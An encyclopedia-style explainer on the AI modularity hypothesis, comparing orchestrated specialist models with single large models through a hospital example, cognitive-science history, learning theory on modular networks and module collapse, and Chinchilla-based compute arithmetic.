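# The AI modularity hypothesis: coordinated specialist modules versus a single large model

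## What the hypothesis claims

The AI modularity hypothesis holds that many specialist AI systems, coordinated by general-purpose language models, can do better than one ever-larger model. The phrase has no single author and covers related arguments from computer science, cognitive science and economics. Proponents claim that modular systems have advantages ranging from lower cost to easier repair.

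Suppose a patient with diabetes and weak kidneys has a cough, and the doctor asks an AI system whether a particular antibiotic is safe. In one hospital, a single large model takes in the chest X-ray, the notes and the list of current drugs, and produces an answer. In another, a general language model takes the same question and calls three other systems: an image reader, which turns the X-ray into a short written report; a records system, which returns the latest kidney results; and a drug-interaction checker, which has to wait for those results because the safe dose depends on them. The general model then combines what the three systems return into an answer for the doctor.

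When the guidance on that antibiotic changes, the second hospital can replace the checker and leave everything else alone. The first has to correct one item of knowledge inside a network that stores all its knowledge together. If the second hospital's system gives a bad answer, staff can look for the error in the X-ray report, the kidney figures and the checker's output. But the general model never receives the X-ray itself, so if the written report omits a faint shadow that matters in a diabetic patient, no later step can recover it.

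### Terms

A *module* is a part of a system that does an identifiable job, depends on other parts mainly through a limited interface, and can be tested or replaced on its own. An *interface* is the agreed form in which one module passes information to another. It can be text, structured data such as a table of lab values, or vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with. The drug checker is a module whose interface might be a list of drugs and a kidney reading as input and a warning or an all-clear as output. The *orchestrator* is the general model that divides the task and combines the results.

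A *monolithic model* is one network that developers train jointly on everything and deploy as a unit. *EMO* (2026), a paper on training more modular networks, points out that developers train, adapt and serve most large language models as a single entity. The term describes how developers build and deploy the model, and plenty of structure may still form inside it. A *specialist* is a model trained or adapted for a narrow domain, and a *generalist* is one trained for broad use.

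All of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Training* adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the training program uses the error in that prediction to change the parameters slightly. *Loss* measures this error, so lower is better. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new data, often for a specific purpose, and is a common way to turn a generalist model into a specialist. *Scaling* means using more parameters, more training tokens and more *compute*, the total amount of calculation. Researchers have found that loss falls in a fairly regular way as models are scaled up. *Inference* means running the finished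 model.

There is also a formal definition. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model *f* modular if one can write its output for an input *x* as

*f*(*x*) = φ(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*), …, *m*ₘ(*x*))

where each *m* is a module with its own parameters and φ combines their outputs. Typically φ includes a routing function, which picks the modules that run, and an aggregation function, which merges what they return, often as a weighted sum. Read literally, this admits nearly everything, because it puts no limit on how much work φ does or how closely the modules depend on one another. Salatiello does in fact count the ordinary layers of a neural network as "implicit" modules. The hypothesis needs the narrower sense. Nobody can replace layer forty of a language model with a layer from an unrelated model and expect the rest to carry on working.

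### Three scales

A system can be modular at three scales, and much confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

The smallest modules are parts of a single network. They sometimes form during training. Interpretability researchers have found, for example, that language models contain induction heads, small circuits that help a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. Designers can also build modules in. In a *mixture of experts*, the network's layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Despite their name, experts in ordinary networks of this kind specialise partly in things like prepositions and punctuation, according to *EMO*, and this is one reason why a subset of them does not work on its own.

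At the middle scale, developers train experts separately and then join them into one model. *KALAVAI* (2026) studies this method with specialists in code, science and fiction that start from the same base model. A router then sends each token to the appropriate specialist.

At the largest scale, the modules are separate systems, as in the second hospital. Each runs by itself and exchanges text or data with the others. A module can be something other than a neural network, such as a database.

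Evidence about modularity at one scale is of little use at another. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for routing questions among separate models and cites the success of mixture-of-experts networks as support. But developers train such a network jointly and deploy it as a unit, so by the definition above it is a monolithic model. A hospital can't use that success to decide whether to buy a separate drug checker. The scales can also nest, since the orchestrator in the second hospital could well be a mixture-of-experts network.

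Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish *architectural modularity*, where designers build distinct modules into a system, from *emergent modularity*, where they train the whole network at once under conditions that encourage specialised parts to form. They argue for modularity of either kind using evidence from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language show little activity during arithmetic and logic, and people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess or reason about cause and effect. From this they infer that a model which uses language as people do will probably need separate machinery for language and for thought. Some of the failures they listed, such as GPT-4's trouble with multiplying large numbers, belong to an older generation of models, and they grant that a system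 without modules could in principle behave the same way. Neither point undermines the distinction between the two kinds of modularity. *EMO* has elements of both, because the designers supply the experts but the division of labour among them emerges from the data.

### Minsky and Fodor

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky came to modularity after seeing the limits of single-purpose programs and single methods. By the late 1970s AI had produced many useful programs, but each did only one thing. Minsky (1996), in the chapter *Smart Machines*, recalled that the chess programs could not recognise text, the text recognisers could not prove theorems, and nobody had a good idea of how to combine them. He and Seymour Papert had met a related problem in an earlier project to build a robot with eyes and hands. One researcher tried to find objects by their edges, which were often hidden or faint, and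 another tried surfaces and textures. No single method was dependable, so the team had to combine several. Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* developed that lesson into a theory in which a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself.

Today's advocates often cite Minsky, though his idea only partly matches theirs. Minsky proposed to reduce unreliability by having several ways of doing the *same* job, as people recognise a friend by face, voice or gait. The second hospital has only one system per job, so if its drug checker fails, no other part can take over.

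The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its technical sense in 1983 by listing nine features. The central one is *informational encapsulation*, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because vision cannot use that knowledge. Critics dispute how far even perception works this way. For instance, people who are shown one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes.

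Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that the central systems that settle beliefs and make plans were not. Later theorists such as Peter Carruthers extended modularity to the whole mind, using a looser idea of what a module is. Quirke and colleagues cite Fodor as support for specialised components but leave out his claim about central systems, even though it matches their own design rather well. Whether an antibiotic suits a particular patient may depend on anything in the notes, so some part of the system needs access to everything, and in the second hospital that part is the general model.

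### Who argues for it now

The broadest current version of the hypothesis is *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology who forecast a world of coordinated AI services in 2019. Drexler treats generality as a specialised job in which large models interpret requests, hold the context and delegate to smaller models that supply depth. He argues that the economics favour this arrangement because the training budget of one large model would pay for many small ones. His most concrete example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of those contain learned models, so Biomni is better evidence of how well a general model can use tools than of what specialist models can do. The essay's survey of industry adoption is weaker evidence, because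 it is a footnote that an AI model wrote by condensing another AI's report. Drexler discloses this and asks readers not to cite its details as facts.

Quirke and colleagues compare the all-purpose model to a general practitioner forced to perform brain surgery. They propose that "judge" models rate what other models do well and that routers send each question to a suitable one. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds model routers. Much of their support comes from analogies to Adam Smith on the division of labour, Friedrich Hayek on dispersed knowledge, and Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently. Models that share a parent or much of their training text probably make many of the same mistakes, and Quirke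 and colleagues expect many specialists to derive from the same large general models.

Salatiello makes the most general case, that modularity is a basic principle of intelligence, in a review that draws on engineering, evolution and the brain as well as AI. But Salatiello also reports that when experimenters do not know how a task divides, and so cannot assign its parts to modules, the modules often fail to specialise and the gains are inconsistent.

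The most detailed blueprint, from Princeton, is *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). It proposes "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one domain, that learn from explicit structures such as knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). The models also need *shared abstractions*, which are concepts that several modules use with the same meaning, and a separate stage that checks the combined answer. For example, if a hospital's records system and its drug checker use different cutoffs for "impaired kidney function", a patient can get the wrong dose even if both systems work correctly.

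### Five claims, strong and weak

Proponents of modularity tend to present its advantages together, but these are five claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

1. Capability: the modular system gets more right, or manages tasks that the single model cannot.
2. Cost: it reaches the same quality with less compute or money. Belova and colleagues expect savings because only the relevant specialists run for a given question. On the other side of the ledger, Quirke and colleagues allow that splitting up questions and passing them around can add delay and overhead.
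3. Robustness: it keeps working when a part breaks, or when inputs differ from the training data. These are separate properties. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, argues for the former, on the ground that one module's failure leaves the others standing. Salatiello offers a mechanism for the latter: irrelevant changes cannot disturb a module that receives only what its job requires.
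4. Interpretability: people can find out why it gave an answer. Belova and colleagues say that engineers can often trace a failure to a specialist, an orchestration decision, an interface or a verification step. That locates the fault without explaining it. The hospital's image reader is still a neural network, and its inner workings may be as obscure as those of any other.
5. Adaptability: developers can add, remove or update a part and leave the rest alone. In a single model, as Mahowald and colleagues note, changing one fact means finding it among the parameters and editing it so that related facts change and unrelated ones do not. A modular system avoids that, though its orchestrator still has to learn when to call a new module and what to do with the output.

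In practice, one of these claims can hold when another fails. A language-based system can match a specialised model's accuracy without matching its efficiency or robustness, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a survey of what happens when language models take over work from specialised ones. Testing only accuracy would miss the differences in efficiency and robustness.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that modular systems are better overall than single large models with the same resources. The weak version is that they are better on some of the five counts, and that these gains outweigh the drawbacks. A hospital that must update its drug guidance every week and explain each decision to a regulator might accept slightly worse answers in exchange for easier updates and explanations. It would then have reason to choose a modular system even if the strong version were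 false.

Belova and colleagues lean towards the strong version. They picture societies of experts that beat giant generalists in every domain, though they state this conditionally. Drexler writes that orchestrated systems "collectively surpass monolithic approaches." Quirke and colleagues start from the premise that no single model can be the best at every task. This is plausible, but it leads to the strong version only if the router usually picks the right specialist. Luthra makes the more modest claim that modular designs complement large single models.

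The opposing view is that one large model trained on everything keeps improving as developers scale it, and that hand-designed divisions hold it back. Salatiello links this position to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson." Defenders of this view can point to general models since GPT-4, which were trained as single networks and have done well at professional exams, reasoning and coding.

### What a fair test has to match

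A claim that a modular system outperforms a monolithic one means little unless we know what resources each one used. A *matched comparison* gives both systems the same amount of a stated resource (training compute, inference compute, data or parameters).

*KALAVAI* shows how much the measured benefit depends on the baseline. With models of 410 million parameters, the fused specialists reached an average loss of 2.218 across code, science and fiction, compared with 2.404 for the best single specialist. This 7.72% improvement is the study's headline result, but only a comparison with a monolithic model bears on the strong version of the hypothesis. A monolithic model trained with the same compute scored 2.229, so the fused model's advantage was about half a percent. The monolithic model was clearly better on fiction, at 2.083 against 2.219, while the fused model was better on code and science.

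Other studies match the modular system and the single model on something else, or don't match them at all. *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for research on model collaboration, reports that groups of models beat individual models in 61% of the settings tried. A group is larger than a single model, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison. The single model had 4.9 billion parameters, equal to three experts plus the gate that weighs them, and the modular system still had the lower loss when the mix of data shifted. The paper warns that this result is not guaranteed in general. Equal parameters need not mean equal compute, so this experiment and the one in *KALAVAI* answer different questions.

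Specialisation also takes labour as well as compute. Drexler attributes its slow progress so far largely to the work of finding people who know the domain, preparing the data, judging the outputs and getting the parts to work together. If a hospital's radiologists spend six months preparing data for an image reader, a comparison at equal compute leaves out that work.

The comparison also depends on what the single model may use. If the second hospital's system has access to the drug database and the large model in the first hospital does not, the test measures access to a database. Giving the large model the same database makes the comparison fairer, but the first hospital then runs a generalist with a tool, which is already a small modular system. *The Illusion of Replacement* points out that a general model may direct a specialised one very effectively without replacing the computation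 that the specialised one performs. To find out which part is responsible for a result, experimenters can use *ablation*, which means disabling or replacing one component and measuring what the system then does worse.

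## Why dividing a problem can make it easier to learn

A matched comparison can show that a modular system did better than a monolithic one, but not why. The usual explanation is older than modern neural networks. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems in nature and society consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and that such systems are much easier to assemble.

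### Simon's watchmakers

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly across subsystems. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms leak a little heat, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room are nearly equal, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature is even throughout the building. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, which work like a module's interface, so one thermometer per room is enough.

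Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, though many real ones do. The economy has it, except that consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry. An orchestrator is similar to consumption in that it deals with every other module.

To explain why such systems are common, Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he was working on.

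If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus's chance of making the 1,000 uninterrupted additions he needs to finish a watch is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora needs only ten in a row for each assembly, and 0.99¹⁰ is about nine in ten. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he loses only about five parts' worth of work per call, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon combined these ratios and estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That is roughly double the true figure, because it counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and take all ten parts. An exact count gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon advised against taking the number seriously as an estimate for evolution,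 and his argument holds with either ratio.

Hora, however, already knows how to divide the watch into parts, so another of Simon's examples is closer to learning. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. Both safes have ten separate dials, but the faulty one is easier to open because the clicks let the burglar check each dial while the others are still wrong.

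### Counting the examples

Data is often the scarce resource in machine learning. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

Suppose a doctor records twelve measurements for each patient as low, normal or high, and wants to predict a risk score. If any combination of readings might matter, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and a learner with no other knowledge has to see them all. But if the score is the sum of six contributions, each of which depends on a separate pair of readings, then each contribution has only 3² = 9 cases, and six small tables with 54 entries in total describe the whole problem. The learner can then predict everyone else's score from just 49 well-chosen patients. It needs fewer than 54 because adding a constant to one table and subtracting it from another leaves the total score unchanged. Going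 from 12 readings to 24 doubles the number of tables but raises the number of combinations to about 282 billion.

This depends on knowing which readings belong together. Twelve readings can form six pairs in 10,395 ways, and if the learner uses the wrong pairs, the tables may be unable to represent the score, no matter how many patients it is trained on.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their input *x* has *m* dimensions, and the target is a sum of *k* functions:

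*y*(*x*) = (1/√*k*) [*y*₁(*U*₁ᵀ*x*) + *y*₂(*U*₂ᵀ*x*) + … + *y*ₖ(*U*ₖᵀ*x*)]

Each *U* is a *projection* that turns the *m* input numbers into *b* numbers, where *b* is much smaller than *m*. In the illustration, *m* is 12, *k* is 6 and *b* is 2, and each projection picks out two readings, but in general a projection can mix all the inputs. The factor 1/√*k* keeps the size of the sum steady as *k* grows. The modular network has the same form as the target, with a small neural network in place of each function. The monolithic network takes in all *m* input numbers at once.

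To calculate the expected error on new data, Boopathy and colleagues treat both networks as linear in their parameters, so each network has a fixed set of features and training only sets the weight of each feature. Under this simplification, the number of examples the monolithic network needs to reach a fixed error grows exponentially with *m*. The modular network's expected error grows only linearly with *m*, and it stops depending on *m* once there are more training examples than parameters. They conclude that the number of examples the modular network needs does not depend on the dimension of the task.

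The exponential growth is partly an assumption. Boopathy and colleagues take from earlier work the premise that the number of ways a target can effectively vary grows exponentially with the dimension of its input. They apply the same premise to the modular network, using *b* as the dimension because each module receives only *b* numbers. The theorem therefore shows what follows if how hard a task is to learn depends on the size of each piece rather than the size of the whole.

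### A rule for finding the pieces

A modular network needs the right projections, but ordinary training often fails to find them. Boopathy and colleagues devised a rule that runs before the main training. For a candidate projection, it calculates how large the network's weights would have to be to fit the training data exactly. They expected a wrong projection to require larger weights, so the rule adjusts the candidate step by step to make those weights as small as possible. It repeats this from a new random start for each module. Then the whole network trains in the usual way.

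They compared a monolithic network, a modular network with random starting projections, and a modular network that used the rule. In the first task, the target was a sum of sine waves, each along its own direction in the input space. The network with the rule needed the fewest examples, but the modular network without it did worse than the monolithic one. On this task, the modular architecture helped only when the rule helped it find the right projections.

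The result was different in a nonlinear version of the task with five inputs and five modules, where the architecture accounted for most of the improvement. The test loss was 1.302 for the monolithic network, 0.555 for the ordinary modular network and 0.393 for the modular network with the rule. The gap between the two modular networks could easily be due to chance, given five runs each and standard errors of 0.136 and 0.099.

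The other main test, Compositional CIFAR-10, joins several small photographs into one long input, and the network must classify each photograph into one of ten classes. Every photograph adds 3,072 numbers to the input. With a fixed number of training examples, the network with the rule was the most accurate, and it remained so as the number of photographs grew. It also worked on combinations of classes that were missing from the training data. Before the main training began, each of its modules was sensitive to a single photograph.

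These tasks suit the method. The sine-wave targets are sums by construction, the photographs are unrelated to one another, and Boopathy and colleagues tailored the rule's measure of similarity between inputs to the structure of each problem. Even so, the number of examples needed grew with the dimension of the task, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks on large inputs. Belova and colleagues, who draw on this work for their societies of small models, mention that the network's division has to match the task's. But they also write that a constant number of samples can be enough "on controlled benchmarks," although the constant comes from the theorem and the experiments did not achieve it.

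### What a single network can find by itself

The assumption of a fixed stock of features matters because real networks learn new features as they train. A plain two-layer network already has the form of the modular target with *b* = 1, since it computes a weighted sum of simple functions, each applied to one projection of the input. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) studies this case and places it in a line of research on how ordinary networks adapt to low-dimensional structure. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), from the same line of research, deals with efficient training on such sums.

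Learning features can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. One example is learning a polynomial that depends on only one direction in a *d*-dimensional input. According to results collected in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025), a standard method with fixed features needs on the order of *dᵖ* examples, where *p* is the polynomial's degree. A plain neural network needs about *dʳ*⁻¹, where *r* is the order of the first non-zero term in a certain series expansion of the polynomial. With 200 dimensions, degree five and *r* equal to 3, the fixed-feature method needs 320 billion examples and the network needs 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So a monolithic network that learns features may need far less data than a linear analysis suggests.

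Kawata and colleagues' own theorem, however, describes a task on which a plain network fails. The data come from several hidden clusters. Each cluster has its own function to learn, plus a shared function that some clusters add and others subtract, so that it cancels out across all the data. The plain network gets opposite corrections for the shared function from different clusters, so it never learns that function.

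A mixture of experts does learn the shared function. The experts start with small random differences, and training magnifies these until each expert has learned a little of one cluster's function. The router can't learn anything useful before then, because the experts are too similar for its choice to matter. Once the router sends each cluster to its own experts, the shared function no longer cancels out and the experts can learn it. The proof requires somewhat more experts than clusters, so that every cluster is likely to get at least one.

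The task is artificial, and the proof relies on an unusual training schedule that resets the experts halfway through and changes the routing rule. Still, the network learns the division from the data without being given cluster labels. The theorem applies only to modules inside a single network.

However, an earlier paper, *One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021), proved that an ordinary two-layer network can learn many unrelated tasks from a single pooled dataset, even if nobody sorts the data by task beforehand. Researchers had long suspected that the tasks would interfere with each other. If the inputs for different tasks form well-separated clusters and each task is a simple linear classification, the network needs about as much data as the separate tasks need in total. For more general functions, the amount of data needed is multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially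 with the number of tasks.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the input indicates the task. If a series of *h* yes-or-no questions about *d* attributes determines which task applies, the data requirement grows by a factor of about *dʰ*. With 20 attributes and five questions, enough to distinguish 32 tasks, that factor is about 3 million. Agarwala and colleagues also showed, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that exponential growth with the number of questions is unavoidable.

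Their experiments were more encouraging. On artificial data in 50 dimensions, a network's error hardly rose as they added clusters. On a table of 11,830 rows of economic data, another network learned to answer database queries, such as the sum or maximum of a column over the rows that meet certain conditions. Its predictions accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the correct answers.

The conflict with Boopathy and colleagues is more likely due to a difference in tasks than to the linear simplification, since Agarwala and colleagues also rely on a linearised picture of training. Agarwala and colleagues study smooth functions that a fairly short power series can approximate, while Boopathy and colleagues allow the target to vary in exponentially many ways. The contrast with Kawata and colleagues probably has more to do with how visible the division is in the input. When clusters are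 well separated, the input clearly shows which task applies. In Kawata and colleagues' data, the signal identifying the cluster is weak compared with the noise, and the clusters pull the network in opposite directions.

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* tries to measure the cost of combining different kinds of data. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when all the domains have the same distribution and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For any model,

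average error across the domains = error on the pooled data + Jensen–Shannon divergence

The equation holds for every model, so the divergence is the same penalty for a single model as for separate experts with a gate. This makes it hard to accept the paper's interpretation of the divergence as a penalty for the single model and a bonus for the gated experts. The favourable bound for the gated model concerns only the error on the pooled data, which a large enough single model could in principle also bring to zero.

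If separate experts have an advantage, it must come from training, where examples from different domains can push the same parameters in opposite directions. The paper's experiments are consistent with this. In one, the model had to continue sequences that counted up in one domain and down in the other. The gated experts beat a larger single network trained on exactly the test mixture when the two domains were about equally common, but the single network won when one domain dominated. In the comparison at 4.9 billion parameters, the gated experts had a loss of 4.734 and the single model had a loss of 4.829, a difference of 2%. Both losses are high for networks of that size, so the gap might shrink with longer training.

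### Modules that fail to specialise

A modular network can only exploit a task's structure if its modules divide the work sensibly. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested whether they do. They compared four designs on artificial tasks built from known rules, and a label in each example indicated which rule applied. For instance, the right answer for the numbers 1 and 2 would be 3 if the label meant "add" and 2 if it meant "multiply." Each modular network had as many modules as the task had rules, so a perfect division was always possible.

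| Design | What decides how much each module contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: one network handles the whole input | Often as good as the modular design, or better, when there are few rules |
| Modular | Each module's confidence, based on the whole input | Better than monolithic overall, but often by a small margin |
| Modular-op | The rule label alone | Slightly better specialisation than the modular design |
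| Ground-truth modular | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule | Best in most experiments, especially with many rules |

The study covered about 20,000 networks of three common types, on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The strong results for the ground-truth design support the theory that a division matching the task helps, and that it helps more as the task gets more complicated. Networks that had to learn the division benefited much less. In direct comparisons between the modular and monolithic designs, the monolithic network still performed better about 40% of the time.

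One reason is *module collapse*, in which a network leaves some of its modules almost unused and others take on several jobs. In one of their examples, with four rules and four modules, one module never became active and another covered two rules. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as

*C* = 1 − *R* × *p*

where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the work that goes to the least-used one. If all four modules do a quarter of the work, *C* is 0. If one module does nothing, *C* is 1.

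Collapse can reinforce itself. A module that happens to do slightly better early in training gets more of the work, improves faster, and so gets still more work. Designers of mixture-of-experts networks commonly add load balancing, which encourages the router to use all the experts. But spreading the work evenly doesn't guarantee that modules will specialise. When Mittal and colleagues activated modules at random, all the modules were used evenly, but none specialised.

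Collapse and poor specialisation both became worse as the number of rules grew, which is when the ground-truth design offered the largest advantage. Choosing the module from the rule label alone helped only a little. A shortage of data cannot explain these failures, because the networks received fresh examples at every step of training. For the same reason, the study tests whether training finds the right division but provides little evidence about how much data a good division saves.

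A network that learns only from errors in its final answer gets no signal that one module has settled on the right job while the others are still wrong. Simon's safe suggests that such a signal would help, because a click at each correct dial setting lets someone find the combination one dial at a time.

### Who or what finds the division

Under the definition in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), systematic generalisation requires "finding the sub-structure as much as exploiting it." The paper analyses linear networks on data in which part of the input combines according to simple rules and part does not. The rule-governed part would be easy to learn by itself, but when the two were mixed, the networks did not learn to rely on that part alone and so did not generalise systematically.

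*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) adds a penalty during training that leads modular connections to form without a designer laying them out. On tasks that combine several component functions, the resulting networks learned the components. They did about as well as other architectures on familiar kinds of input and much better on inputs from regions that the training data had left out, although the tasks were again modular by design.

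The training data can also reveal a problem's structure. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on combinations of features they had not seen together. More images of the same combinations did not close the gap, but a wider variety of combinations helped. A network that has seen only red cars and blue boats, for example, can fit its data without learning to separate colour from object.

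Making the network larger may not have the same effect. *COGITAO* (2025) used visual puzzles to test how well models recombine what they have learned. It found no clear improvement on new combinations as models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, although other researchers had suggested that scale would help. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

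The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem. Salatiello concludes that developers should stop looking for one good general architecture and build modules for particular problems. But a division into modules is also a built-in assumption, so no single division suits every problem either. The pairs of readings that make one risk score easy to learn would make another impossible to learn. Salatiello accepts that modular systems are hard to design well and proposes the brain as a guide to what the modules should do.

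For some applications, people have already found a workable division. Radiology, laboratory testing and pharmacy were separate fields with settled ways of passing results to one another long before hospitals had AI, so the designers of the second hospital's system could copy that arrangement. Developers of a general assistant have no such arrangement for most of what users will ask. They must guess at a division or train a system that can find one, and either way, how much less data they need depends on how well the division fits the task.

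## The compute cost of many small models and one large one

Drexler's economic argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* rests on a calculation that the training budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The arithmetic is correct for a particular way of training, but it leaves out several costs, some of them large.

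### Why cost grows with the square of size

To process one token, a language model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In training, the program must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much calculation again. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is therefore

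training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Larger models make good use of more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute, and concluded that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting 20*N* for *D* gives 120*N*², so a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train, rather than the ten times it would take if *D* were fixed.

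"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule for balancing model size against training data by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The square relationship between training compute and model size is an empirical finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that loss falls at nearly the same rate with more parameters as with more tokens, so the best ratio between them stays almost constant. A 2020 estimate put much more of any extra compute into model size and less into training text. Under that estimate, Drexler's budget would have been enough to train about 23 models of 50 billion parameters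 instead of 100. Mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, reduce compute by a constant factor but do not change how it grows with model size.

### What a smaller model gives up

Drexler infers that the small models can together hold 10 to 100 times as much information as the large one. Individually, though, each of them predicts text less well. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss:

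*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that these constants fit them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The table uses both sets of constants, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

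| | One model of 500 billion | 100 models of 50 billion | 10,000 models of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.5 trillion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Training tokens per model | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Training tokens in total | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Loss of each model, 2022 constants | 1.827 | 1.963 | 2.236 |
| Loss of each model, corrected constants | 1.895 | 1.994 | 2.219 |
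| Cut in perplexity needed to catch up | none | 9% to 13% | 28% to 34% |

*Perplexity* expresses the loss as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. With the 2022 constants, it is 6.2 for the large model and 7.1 for a model of 50 billion parameters. Specialising would have to cut a small model's perplexity in its own domain by 9% to 13% just to make up for its size.

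These figures are only an illustration. The largest model in the 2022 data had about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to larger training runs. Developers have also changed their data and methods since 2022.

### Paying for the general core once

So far, each specialist starts from scratch, so a cardiology model and a tax model both use much of their compute to learn grammar and common knowledge. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, measured the effect of this duplication. They sorted web text into 16 clusters of related documents and trained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and trained each on its own cluster. Total compute was fixed, so more shared training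 left less for the specialists.

With 1.3 billion parameters per model, specialists trained from scratch did much worse than a single model trained on everything. Specialists that began with enough shared training did better than the single model. The exception was a set of models with 125 million parameters, which did best without any shared training. Even a sixteenth of the budget was more than enough text for models of that size.

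The shared phase is long because an extra token of general training helps all 16 domains, while an extra token of specialist training helps only one. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only once a specialist token improves performance in its own domain at least 16 times as much as a general token does. By the same reasoning, the threshold for 100 specialists would be 100 times.

In the largest test with 1.3 billion parameters, the best plan used about 340 billion of the 720 billion tokens to train the shared model and split the rest among 16 specialists, about 24 billion each. Over 90% of each specialist's total training text was therefore general, so the specialists look more like variants of one general model than like independent models.

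These specialists had perplexities 9.33% lower on average than a single model of the same size, across five specialised kinds of text. Seto and colleagues also estimate that at large budgets the single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match them. But a developer with that much compute would normally train a larger model, so it is more useful to compare the specialists with a larger model trained with equal compute. On eight question-answering benchmarks, specialists with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed a single model with 6.7 billion by 0.6%, despite being about two and a half times smaller. Specialists with 1.3 billion parameters, about five times smaller than the single model, did worse than it. Drexler's specialists are 10 or 100 times smaller than a single large model.

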